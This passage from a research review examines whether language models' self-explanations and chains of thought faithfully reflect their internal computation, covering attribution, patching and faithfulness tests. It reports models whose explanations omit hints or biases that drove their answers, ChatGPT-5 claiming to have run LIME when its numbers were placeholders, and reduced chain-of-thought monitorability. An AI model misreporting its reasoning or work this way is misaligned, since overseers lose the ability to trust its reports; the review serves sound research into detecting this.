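The coefficient b(s, t) is the influence of sentence s on sentence t. For a question of 5 sentences and a response of 40, computing the coefficients takes 45 forward passes on edited texts and one on the original, far fewer than resampling requires.

On GSM8K, AttriCoT outperformed the hiding method from *Thought Anchors* by up to 15% to 30%, depending on the model, in a test that perturbs the text in order of the scores. A method does well on this test if it predicts what happens when text is missing, which is close to what AttriCoT measures. The result doesn't show that the scores would predict what the model writes after a different sentence.

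### How far do the measures agree?

Bogdan and colleagues compared their measures with rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and hiding, for pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, for pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
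| Resampling and attention from receiver heads, for single sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Hiding and attention from receiver heads, for single sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The measures agree consistently but weakly. The first correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains and the third in 18. But a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so a sentence's score on one measure is usually a poor predictor of its score on another.

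The researchers call the correlation between resampling and hiding substantial, given that the two methods capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Both points are fair. A direct effect can differ greatly from a total one, since a plan may have little direct effect on the final sentence and still determine it through the sentences in between. But some of the agreement may come from distance alone if neighbouring sentences affect each other most on both measures. The results therefore support the claim that some sentences matter much more than others, but they don't justify substituting one measure for another.

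### The same methods on criminal cases

JeaniceK and colleagues tried these methods on their invented criminal cases in March 2026. This was a five-day project at the end of a training course, so the results are suggestive at best. They resampled the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the 18 cases with divided verdicts. Replacing some single sentences changed the outcome by 40 to 100 percentage points, so this reasoning had anchors too, but most of them recalled facts of the case rather than expressing plans or doubts.

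The researchers suggest that the task explains the difference, because a verdict depends on weighing many facts while a maths problem requires a sequence of steps. This is plausible, but the chains also contained many factual sentences, which could have supplied most of the anchors even if they were individually no more influential than other kinds.

Attention was again a poor guide to importance, with a correlation of 0.23 between the two. Attention went mainly to recent sentences, and most anchors received less than average. *Thought Anchors* reports a similar correlation of 0.22, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 0.23 is an ordinary correlation and uses average attention rather than attention from receiver heads.

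When the researchers deleted sentences from the reasoning of a smaller Llama model, the largest effects were usually on the next sentence. Deleting a sentence about the legal threshold for the amount of cocaine also affected one 16 sentences later, but both contained the words "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", so the model may just have been copying a phrase. Similarly, deleting a fact from the charges mainly affected the sentences that restated it. To see whether the model drew any conclusions from the fact, the researchers would have had to delete the restatements too, which they didn't have time to do.

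They also saw very little overlap between the sentences that scored highly on different measures, and contrast this with "high correlations" in *Thought Anchors*. Those correlations were only about 0.2, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds. The team judged the overlap by looking at examples and did not calculate it. They also used the 70-billion-parameter model for resampling and an 8-billion-parameter model for deletion, so some of the disagreement may come from the models rather than the measures.

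### Explaining a single wrong word

When a model makes a mistake, researchers can ask a narrower question, namely why it wrote one particular word instead of a better one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did this in April 2026 for failures on four standard benchmarks. They explain the difference

Δ = score of the wrong token − score of the right token

where the scores are the model's logits. If a model answers "Houston" instead of "Austin", for example, the words that call for a city raise both scores and largely cancel out. What remains should show why it preferred Houston. The researchers divide Δ among the cells one layer at a time, from the top of the grid down to the input tokens, with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation.

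The comparison needs a single wrong token, the first at which the model went off course. Replacing that token with an alternative had to put the model back on a correct path, and the scores had to differ by more than 1. Only about a fifth of 926 failures met these conditions, from 17% on long agentic tasks to 41% on mathematics.

Among these cases, most failures in following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent were visible in the scores of the input tokens. Most commonly, the model gave too little weight to something relevant. In one example, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma, as it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. In a separate test, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens typically reversed the model's preference for the wrong token, which is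 stronger evidence than the scores alone.

Mathematics was harder, and many of the errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers. In one case, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately 1.4 and then added a 0, where the correct next digit is 1. All the necessary numbers were in the text, so the mistake probably lay in how the model combined them. A score for each token, or even for each cell, can show which numbers the model used without showing how it combined them.

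Tan and colleagues also point out that some failures build up over several steps, with no single token at which the reasoning goes wrong. They suggest comparing whole phrases or steps instead, but haven't tested this.

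## What can the model's own explanation reveal?

An explanation in words can name the operation a model carried out, which a saliency score cannot do. How much we can trust the explanation depends partly on what the model had access to while writing it, which differs between three kinds of self-explanation.

| Kind of self-explanation | What the model can draw on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of thought before the answer | The question, the chain so far and the cells over both | The forward pass that will choose the answer, which hasn't happened yet |
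| An account requested after the answer | The earlier text, including the answer, and the cells over it | A record of which cells the answer depended on |
| The output of a model trained to describe internal states | Whatever researchers supply, such as a vector copied from a cell | The rest of the original run |

A model can state a method in its chain of thought and then not follow it. If asked to explain its answer afterwards, it can write any justification that fits, because the answer is already in the text.

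### Is an explanation just another run?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output can't describe the computation behind it. When a user asks for an explanation, the model predicts one token after another, as it did for the answer. This is "simply another execution of the language model", and it doesn't inspect the run that produced the answer. The explanation can't reflect information about the earlier run that the later one can't access. Sarkar thinks this holds whether the user asks for the answer and the explanation together or separately. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the output they are meant to explain.

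The argument depends on that condition, which transformers usually don't meet. When a user asks why the model said "Austin", the run that writes the explanation can still access the earlier computation through the key-value cache. Models can sometimes describe the contents of such computation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it named implanted concepts.

But access to the cache doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, because the cache contains what the model computed without recording which parts affected the answer. Researchers had to edit Gemma's cells to find out which copy of "Texas" it used, and a model writing an explanation can't run that experiment. It might report "Texas" because that was readable in the cache, even if the answer came from a memorised link.

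An explanation can also be right even if the model has no access to its own reasoning. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that a model might imitate people well enough, both when it answers and when it explains, for the two to agree without the model having any knowledge of itself. Sarkar gives a good reason not to trust explanations by default, but experiments are needed to show how often they are accurate.

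### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reported that models' explanations sometimes conceal what influenced their answers. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) summarises this finding and a similar one from 2024: social biases influenced the models' answers, while the explanations cited less influential concepts.

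In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. They found chains of thought that failed to mention the hint even though it was critical to the answer, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, or how well a reader can use it to oversee the model, had decreased.

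Madsen and colleagues tested explanations whose claims can be checked. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. The user asks the model to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would accept the applicant, and the model replaces the degree with one in computer science. The researchers then submit the edited résumé in a new session, and the explanation passes the test if the model accepts the applicant. They use a new session because, in the original one, the model might accept the applicant only because the user had just asked for an edit with that result.

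They tested two other kinds of explanation in the same way. In one, the model listed the words it needed for its decision, and in the other it blacked them out. Without those words, it should no longer be able to decide. The results for five models and four datasets showed no simple pattern. The largest Llama 2 model's edits passed the test only on film reviews, and its word lists passed only on two of the other three tasks. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful kind of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacked-out texts for the larger Falcon model.

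Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many different edits might turn a rejection into an acceptance, so one that works doesn't show that the biology degree was the original reason. And a model could pass the blacking-out test by removing the whole text, though Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tried this with yes-or-no questions. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model answered no. The observer then had to predict the model's answer if someone altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins.

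The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is within the sampling error for about 100 questions of each of seven types, and practice could also account for some of the gain. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The bowling explanation suggests why more accurate predictions may be hard. It lists the statuettes' shape and weight, their purpose as awards, and the damage they would suffer, so a reader can't tell which objection was decisive.

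Two language models acting as judges gained far more, about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But unlike the people, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. Overall accuracy is therefore

overall accuracy = share of questions guessed × accuracy of those guesses

In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it could read GPT-4's chains of thought. Most of the gain came from guessing more often. The model guessed on 91.4% of questions instead of 56.6%, while the accuracy of its guesses rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If its guesses had stayed at 84.3% accuracy, its overall accuracy would still have reached 77%.

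A larger study avoids this problem by requiring a prediction every time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. The two profiles in most pairs came from real datasets and differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

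normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise from 70% to 80% gives a score of 0.33, because the explanation removes a third of the errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study scored about 0.05, though they were predicting an older model's behavior on different questions.

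Explanations sometimes made predictions worse. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

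On a task about people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two profiles differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. This wider pattern differs from this example, which looks like a hidden preference about gender. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the features that matter most to a task.

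### Why a good prediction doesn't locate anything

Suppose a model's explanation for answering "Austin" is that it identified the state and recalled its capital. A reader could use this explanation to predict correctly that the model would answer "Sacramento" for Oakland. But the model would give the same answers if it had memorised a separate link between each city and its state capital. Prediction therefore tests whether an explanation describes the pattern in a model's behaviour, which many different computations can produce.

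Conversely, an explanation such as "The decisive information moved to the last token at layer 25" could accurately describe how the model processed the Dallas prompt but be useless for predicting its answer about Oakland. Hong and Roth therefore don't claim that the explanations they tested were faithful to the model's internal process.

### Training a model to describe its own states

Li and colleagues tried to connect explanations to the computation by training models on the results of interpretability experiments. They left the model under study, the target, unchanged. The explainer was a separately trained copy of the target or a different model. They used three kinds of question:

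- What does a direction stand for? The researchers put a vector from Llama-3.1-8B into the explainer's input in place of a word, and the explainer described the texts in which that direction is active. The training labels came from a public database of descriptions that another language model had written.
- What would a patch do? The target completes "Paris is the capital of", but with cells from a run on "Rome is the capital of" pasted in at one token. The explainer receives their average as a vector and has to say whether the answer changes, and to what. The researchers got the labels by carrying out the patches.
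- What would removing a hint do? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer has to say how the answer would change without it. For the labels, the researchers ran the target with and without the hint.

They call their main idea the privileged access hypothesis. It predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. For patches and hints, they measured how often the explainer got the entire outcome right:

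| Task | Target | Explainer from the target | Explainer from the other model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patch | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Explainers made from the target model did better in all four comparisons. Training also made a large difference. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on about two thirds of the test questions, but before training Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

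The results were less clear when explainers described directions. A language model scored how well each description matched its label, from 0 to 100. The explainer made from the target itself, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 76.2, compared with 70.3 for one made from Qwen3-8B. But explainers made from the older Llama-3-8B and from an instruction-tuned version of the target scored 77.0 and 77.1, so the target had no advantage over close relatives, which encode the same text in very similar vectors. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the target's vectors into its own, and 74.1 when the researchers trained the conversion beforehand. Here, privileged access seems to mean mainly that the explainer and target encode text in similar ways.

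The scores also depend on imperfect labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with a score of zero and attributed only about 27% of them to mistakes by the explainer. One direction was active on phrases like "rather than", and the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the label described technical terms about computation.

An explainer can also predict the effects of patches without reading much from internal states. When the researchers trained the Qwen explainer without the pasted vector, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than the Llama explainer achieved with the vector. It apparently could rely on knowing how Qwen usually answers and how easily a patch changes those answers. The hint task supplies no internal vector, so a copy of Qwen may do well just by predicting Qwen's answer to the question without the hint.

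Mayne and colleagues found that a model's self-explanations helped predictors more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. They attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. But a model that applies the same criteria to every patient can state those criteria without using any information about how it reached a particular diagnosis.

Trained explainers have an advantage over ordinary explanations for locating a computation because their claims about patches refer to particular tokens and layers, and a researcher can check those claims by carrying out the patch. However, each patch covered a quarter of the layers (nine in Qwen), which is too coarse to find a switch between two neighbouring layers like the handoff in Gemma. The tests also used single facts, not reasoning over several steps. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with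 more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Are the tests fair to explanations?

Many tests of faithfulness alter the question or the chain of thought and check whether the effect on the answer matches the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that these tests don't suit language models. A model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also rely on stored knowledge instead of the text, and still judge the sentiment of a review after all the words that express it are removed.

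The last point only partly supports their case. If a model's explanation attributes its answer to certain words, but the model gives the same answer without them, that is a reason to doubt the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. The point about random variation is stronger. Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per question from each model, so a reversal like GPT-5.2's could in principle be due to chance, although Claude's similar behaviour makes that less likely.

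Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions. For example, a model might list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

Le and colleagues propose improving the tests by controlling how strong each alteration is. Their scale runs from 0, for a change that doesn't interfere with the reasoning, to 3, for one that clearly shifts support to another of the listed answers. A large change in meaning can still be weak on this scale if the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Le and colleagues had a language model rate alterations on the scale, and its ratings correlated at about 0.89 with a human annotator's. The distance between vector representations of the original and altered texts,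 a common measure of similarity, was almost unrelated to the human ratings.

They then rated the altered chains from an earlier faithfulness study. In every dataset, more than half had a strength of 0 or 1. A model that kept its answer after such a change had done nothing inconsistent, so counting it as a failure would make explanations look less faithful than they are. Le and colleagues instead calculate a separate flip rate for each strength s:

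FR(s) = share of answers that change after alterations of strength s

A consistent model should have a high FR(3) and a low FR(0). On one set of science questions, strong changes to the question altered 84% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers, while strong changes to its chain altered only 29%. But across the datasets, even harmless rewording of the questions often changed more than 20% of answers, which supports the complaint about sensitivity to wording. This rate, FR(0), also gives researchers a baseline for judging the effect of strong changes.

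Controlling for strength doesn't solve the problem of stored knowledge. For a smaller Llama model on questions about sport, the gap between FR(3) and FR(0) was 96 points for altered chains and only 13 for altered questions. Le and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen these questions in training and remembered the answers. Strong changes to chains were also rare, fewer than 10% for most models, so the estimates of FR(3) for chains are uncertain. Even a model that passes at every strength may have reached its answer by a different internal process from the one it describes. Le and colleagues say detecting this requires analyzing the model's internals.

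## What is gained by combining self-explanation, accuracy and saliency?

If a model's explanation for answering "Austin" is that Dallas is in Texas, researchers can look for "Texas" in the grid. But they can't tell from the explanation which cell to examine, or whether the model used that step.

Saliency and accuracy tests can help fill these gaps, so the three kinds of evidence could be used in sequence. The explanation provides a candidate step, saliency indicates where that step may act, and an accuracy test checks whether changing the step there changes the answer as predicted. This procedure is a proposal, and no published study appears to have applied all of it to the same questions. The closest is *What Would Falsify It?* by Eftekharizadeh (2026), which studies how models explain answers whose cause is known. Other researchers have built parts of the procedure.

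### The procedure, step by step

The simplest case is a set of two-step questions like the Dallas one, where researchers know the intermediate step and the model answers with its next token. They would proceed as follows:

1. Split the questions into a development set and a test set. Use the development set to settle how to ask for an explanation, what counts as naming the step, which layers to search, how large an edit to make and how high a saliency score has to be. Then stop changing these choices.
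2. Record the model's answer to each test question, ask for an explanation, and note whether it names the step.
3. Compute a saliency score for the step in every cell of the chosen layers, and pick the cell with the highest score.
4. Write down what the edit should do. Swapping "Texas" for "California" should produce "Sacramento", so a change to "Houston" would count as a failure.
5. Make the swap, then run the controls.
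6. Do the same for every question, including those where the explanation omits the step or the highest score is below the threshold.

The last item is easy to neglect. If researchers tested only the steps the model named, they couldn't tell whether a swap is more likely to work when the model names the step.

The saliency score has to measure the contribution of "Texas" and not that of the whole cell. One way is to apply gradient × input to a single direction:

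score(i, l) = (d · x(i, l)) × (d · ∂F/∂x(i, l))

Here d is a unit vector for "Texas", and F is the score for "Austin" minus the score for a plausible wrong capital. If the cell contains 3 units of "Texas" and each extra unit would raise F by 0.5, the step scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 in that cell.

The controls rule out other reasons why a swap might succeed. A random edit of the same size shows how often any such disturbance produces the predicted answer, and the same swap in a low-scoring cell of the same layer shows whether the location matters. A third control repeats the edit on a different question. If the "California" direction contains a little "Sacramento", the swap could produce the right capital without changing which state the model represents. If the edit does change the state, it should also produce "Los Angeles" when the question asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas.

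### An invented example

Suppose we run this procedure on 200 two-step questions and get the following results. All the figures are invented.

| What points to the step | Questions | Swap gives the predicted answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and saliency | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Explanation only | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Saliency only | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Neither | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The explanation names the step in 160 questions, and the swap works in 95 of those:

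success given the explanation = (80 + 15) / (100 + 60) = 59%

Saliency points to the step in 120 questions:

success given saliency = (80 + 8) / (100 + 20) = 73%

The explanation helps predict whether the swap works, even when saliency is already known. Among the questions with high saliency, the swap works in 80% of the 100 where the explanation names the step and 40% of the 20 where it doesn't. Because the second group is small, its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 20% to 60%, but still below 80%. The rate with saliency alone is 73%, only seven points below the rate with both, because it already includes the 100 questions where the explanation agrees. Saliency helps more than the explanation does. Among the questions where the model names the step, the rate rises from 25% to 80% when saliency is also high.

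A researcher who requires both would miss 25 of the 105 questions in which the swap works. Both point to the step in 100 questions, and the swap works in 80 of those.

### When the evidence disagrees

In 45 of the invented questions, the model names the step, but saliency is low and the swap fails. The model may have taken the memorised shortcut and still given the usual explanation. Or it may represent the state in a form that the chosen direction misses, which would explain both the low saliency and the failed swap. Copying in the whole cell from the Oakland prompt can help distinguish the two. If that produces "Sacramento" at a layer where swapping the city's name doesn't, the cell probably contains the state in another form.

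In another 20 questions, the explanation and saliency both point to the step, but the swap doesn't change the answer. The gradient-based score may overestimate the effect of a full swap. The model may also have a second route to the answer, or later layers may compensate for the edit through self-repair. Recording the change in F would reveal an effect too weak to change the answer, and editing several cells at once might reveal a second route.

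The opposite disagreement occurs in eight questions, where saliency is high and the swap works but the model never mentions the step. The model seems to use the step without reporting it, but the explanation may have expressed it in words that the scoring rule missed, or ended too early. Eftekharizadeh searched 8,464 explanations for mentions that an automatic detector had overlooked and found eight. In seven of them, a 48-token limit had cut the explanation off just before the word the detector was meant to match.

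*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats both kinds of mismatch as errors. It removes outside information, such as a user's suggestion, to test whether models correctly disclose that an answer depends on it. A model fails if it leaves out something that influenced the answer or credits something that didn't. We need both error rates because a model could avoid all omissions by crediting everything. In the invented example, the model leaves out the step in only 10 of the 105 questions where the swap works, but it names the step in 65 of the 95 where the swap fails, so its explanations alone would be poor evidence.

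### Explaining an answer with a known cause

Eftekharizadeh's study shows why the controls matter. It uses 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each question is preceded by a sentence stating that a domain expert concluded that the answer is a particular option, which is always wrong. With this sentence in the prompt, three models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because", they credited the expert in 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases.

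The expert's sentence often changed the answer, but the explanation rarely mentioned it. The study tests whether the part of the model's computation that writes the explanation is still affected by the sentence. It looks for three kinds of internal evidence. In the three main models, each kind at first seemed to show such an effect but then failed its control.

One approach was to rank the model's components by how much they contributed to the sentence's effect on the explanation. The top components recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as random components of the same kind from the same layers, short of the ratio of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance. The method can succeed when the effect is strong. In earlier work, a different hint had a large effect on the answer itself, and 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of it.

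Another approach was to copy component states from the run that produced the answer into the run that wrote the explanation. This moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. But copying from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting a state from another run, regardless of which run it was.

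Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named, and then edited the cells along those directions. In the model with the largest effect, the edit did much more than a random direction with similar statistical properties. A stricter control used the same fitting procedure after scrambling the labels that said which option the expert had named:

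share explained by the control = |effect of the scrambled direction| / |effect of the real direction|

This share was between 61% and 76%. The study required the upper end of the share's 95% interval to be below 50%, so the result failed. If the random direction had been the only comparison, the result would have looked like a success.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass on one measure. But the real and control edits differed in size, which could account for some of the difference. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the model had to explain the same answer while the expert's opinion switched from agreeing with it to contradicting it. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports the pass with both alternative explanations.

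A failed control means only that the experiment hasn't established an influence at that place, with that edit, so the study doesn't conclude that the explanations ignore the expert. In the combined procedure, three favourable results together aren't strong evidence if each would have appeared anyway. The scrambled-label control belongs in step 5 whenever researchers fit the direction for "Texas" from examples.

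### Using explanations to narrow a search

A model's explanation of its own decision can save work even when it is unreliable. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model decides whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 are for the same camera. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B on ten datasets. Each model had to give its decision, score how much each field or word had mattered, and propose an edit that would reverse the decision.

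The researchers compared these self-explanations with methods that alter the records many times and observe the model's decisions. In a deletion test of the scores, where a smaller area under the curve is better, the self-explanations had areas of 0.15 to 0.32, while the other methods stayed below 0.1. The models' proposed edits reversed 63% to 81% of decisions at the field level, compared with 82% to 100% for the other methods.

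This comparison favours methods that search by altering records, since the evaluation also alters records. One of them, CERTA, keeps changing a record until the decision reverses, so its edits are guaranteed a perfect score. But the self-explanations had other weaknesses. For Claude and Llama, different prompts often produced quite different rankings of the same fields, with rank correlations mostly between 0 and 0.5.

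Asking the models how they had calculated their scores didn't help much. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a linear model to the results, but in several replies it said its numbers were illustrative placeholders. Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it hadn't run the full method. Llama's account changed from one record to the next.

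Teofili and colleagues then built a hybrid called Ellmer. It asks for an explanation with three different prompts, keeps the fields or words that appear most often among the top scores, and alters only those. When CERTA did the search, Ellmer's areas differed from those of the full search by about 0.01 on average. The paper reports a token saving of one to two orders of magnitude in its results section, but of up to one order of magnitude in its abstract.

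Ellmer uses explanations as suggestions to test, as the combined procedure would. A wrong suggestion wastes some computation but doesn't become a finding. A missing suggestion does more harm, because the search may never test a field that the model didn't mention. Ellmer also works only with words in the input, so it couldn't find "Texas" in the Dallas prompt.

The suggestions may improve as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured how often a model's own proposed edits changed its prediction, and found that this rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Researchers could also take suggestions from explainers that make claims about particular layers, like those Li and colleagues trained on the results of patching.

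### Can someone else follow the steps?

Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, checks explanations by having another system carry them out. A model has to describe its solution as a series of operations, without giving any intermediate numbers or the answer. A second system, made up of GPT-4o-mini and tools such as a calculator, receives the steps but not the question. The main measure is

consistency = questions that both get right / questions that the original model gets right

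When GPT-4o-mini also wrote the explanations, consistency averaged 98% on GSM8K and 95% on MATH across four prompting methods, with 200 questions per dataset. It averaged only 39% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Consistency also depended on the prompting method. On BIG-Bench Hard, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and a method that asks for a plan first had similar accuracy, at 71.5% and 70%, but their consistency was 96% and 46%.

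Consistency, which Yang treats as an audit of faithfulness, instead measures whether the written steps are enough for a second system to reach the answer. "Find the state that contains Dallas, then name its capital" would pass even if the model that wrote it had memorised "Austin". A faithful account could also fail because the second system doesn't know a fact that the first one recalled, which probably explains part of the low figure on HotpotQA. In the combined procedure, this check could remove explanations that are too incomplete to test, before researchers spend time on swaps.

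TRUE also has a form of attribution. It groups similar problems, identifies recurring kinds of mistakes, and adds or removes the conditions behind them to see how accuracy changes. It gives each kind of mistake a Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the mistakes could be added. In one group of MATH problems, calculating areas had the highest value, at 0.37. The ranking of mistakes was only moderately stable, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.44 between repeated analyses of 40 problems. TRUE combines explanations, accuracy and attribution, but it attributes errors to features of a group of problems, not to cells or written sentences.

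### Combining signals without changing the model

The IAR framework, from May 2026, combines two measures of individual tokens in a chain of thought. One comes from *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), which found that the information cells share with the right answer peaks at certain tokens, often words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Preventing models from writing these words harmed their reasoning, while suppressing other tokens had little effect.

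*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) provides the other measure. It tracks the predicted word probabilities from layer to layer and calls a token deep-thinking if they get close to their final values only in the last layers.

IAR checks whether the peaks are also deep-thinking tokens, and whether the same peaks return when the model solves a problem again. Its developers tested three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, code, logic and common-sense questions. On average, 82% of the peaks were deep-thinking tokens. But deep-thinking tokens made up 46% to 76% of all the tokens the models generated, so a randomly chosen token would often be one too.

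The peaks were also unstable across runs. The developers ran each mathematics problem three times and divided the number of tokens that peaked in all three runs by the number that peaked in any of them. This ratio averaged between 0.09 and 0.28, depending on the model, so the peaks in one run are a poor guide to where they will occur in the next.

The developers also sort problems by the quality of the reasoning. When all three answers are right, they call the reasoning genuine if at least one peak recurs and lucky if none does. They report that genuine reasoning has fewer peaks. The figures for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model indicate the opposite, since 99 of the 120 lucky problems had no peaks, while genuine ones must have at least one by definition. The label "lucky" isn't justified either, since a model can reason well without producing the same peaks twice.

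IAR doesn't involve prompting the model for an explanation or editing its cells. Adding another correlated measure can shorten a list of candidate tokens, but it can't replace the test in step 5.

### Should the three kinds of evidence agree?

One objection to combining self-explanation, accuracy and saliency is that they measure different quantities. The measures in *Thought Anchors* had rank correlations of only about 0.2 with one another, and even methods with the same purpose can give conflicting results.

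Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, give an example. They change a few words of a question so that the answer changes, and patch in the original cells one at a time. Measuring the effects on the answer and on the explanation yields two grids, which they compare by their cosine:

causal faithfulness = cos(grid for the answer, grid for the explanation)

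An earlier measure makes the same comparison with SHAP, which scores each input word by its average effect over many combinations of the others. On a set of common-sense questions, that measure gave the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 chat model 89 out of 100 and the 27-billion one 15, which would suggest that the smaller model explains itself far better. With patching, the two models scored almost the same, 39 and 37.

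Yeo and colleagues also checked which words each method rates as important when a model has to spot an illogical sentence. In the altered versions of the questions, SHAP scored the changed words above the rest in only 12% of cases, while patching did so in nearly 95%. They take this as evidence against SHAP. But the two runs in a patching experiment differ only because of the changed words, so patching is bound to score those words higher to some extent.

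The combined procedure doesn't need the explanation and saliency to agree, though. In the invented example, they give the same verdict in 120 of 200 questions, or 60%. Since the explanation names the step in 80% of questions and saliency points to it in 60%, we would expect them to agree by chance in

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

Self-explanation, accuracy and saliency agree barely more than they would by chance, yet each improves the prediction of whether the swap will work. Researchers should report that improvement, estimated on questions they didn't use to set the thresholds.

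### Shared mistakes

Combining two kinds of evidence helps only if their errors don't always fall on the same steps. Suppose that, among steps the model doesn't use, the explanation wrongly identifies 40% and saliency 30%. If these errors are independent, both are wrong for 12% of the steps. If saliency errs only where the explanation does, both are wrong for 30%, so requiring both to identify a step removes none of saliency's errors.

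Shared errors are likely because the same associations can affect everything a model does. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes hidden factors, such as tendencies from the training data, that may influence both a model's decision and its explanation. For example, even if a model had memorised "Austin", Texas could appear in both its explanation and its cells because the model associates Dallas with Texas. In another sign of shared errors, Teofili and colleagues found that Claude's explanations were much less faithful when its decision was wrong, with two of the three prompts. Explanations may therefore be least reliable where researchers most want to understand a mistake.

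The swap helps because it tests the step directly instead of counting votes. But it can share errors with the saliency score if both use the same direction. To avoid this, researchers could compute saliency with the J-lens direction and make the edit with averaged cells from other prompts, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the intermediate results of a sum. Methods that rely on different approximations are less likely to fail on the same questions.

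### Chance findings and cost

The Dallas prompt leaves 68 cells in which the model might work out the state. If we tried a swap in each and used a 5% significance threshold, we would expect three or four false findings even if no cell mattered. With ten candidate steps, we would run 680 tests and expect about 34 false findings. Saliency reduces the number of swaps, but we are still searching when we pick the best-looking cell, so we have to confirm the result on new questions.

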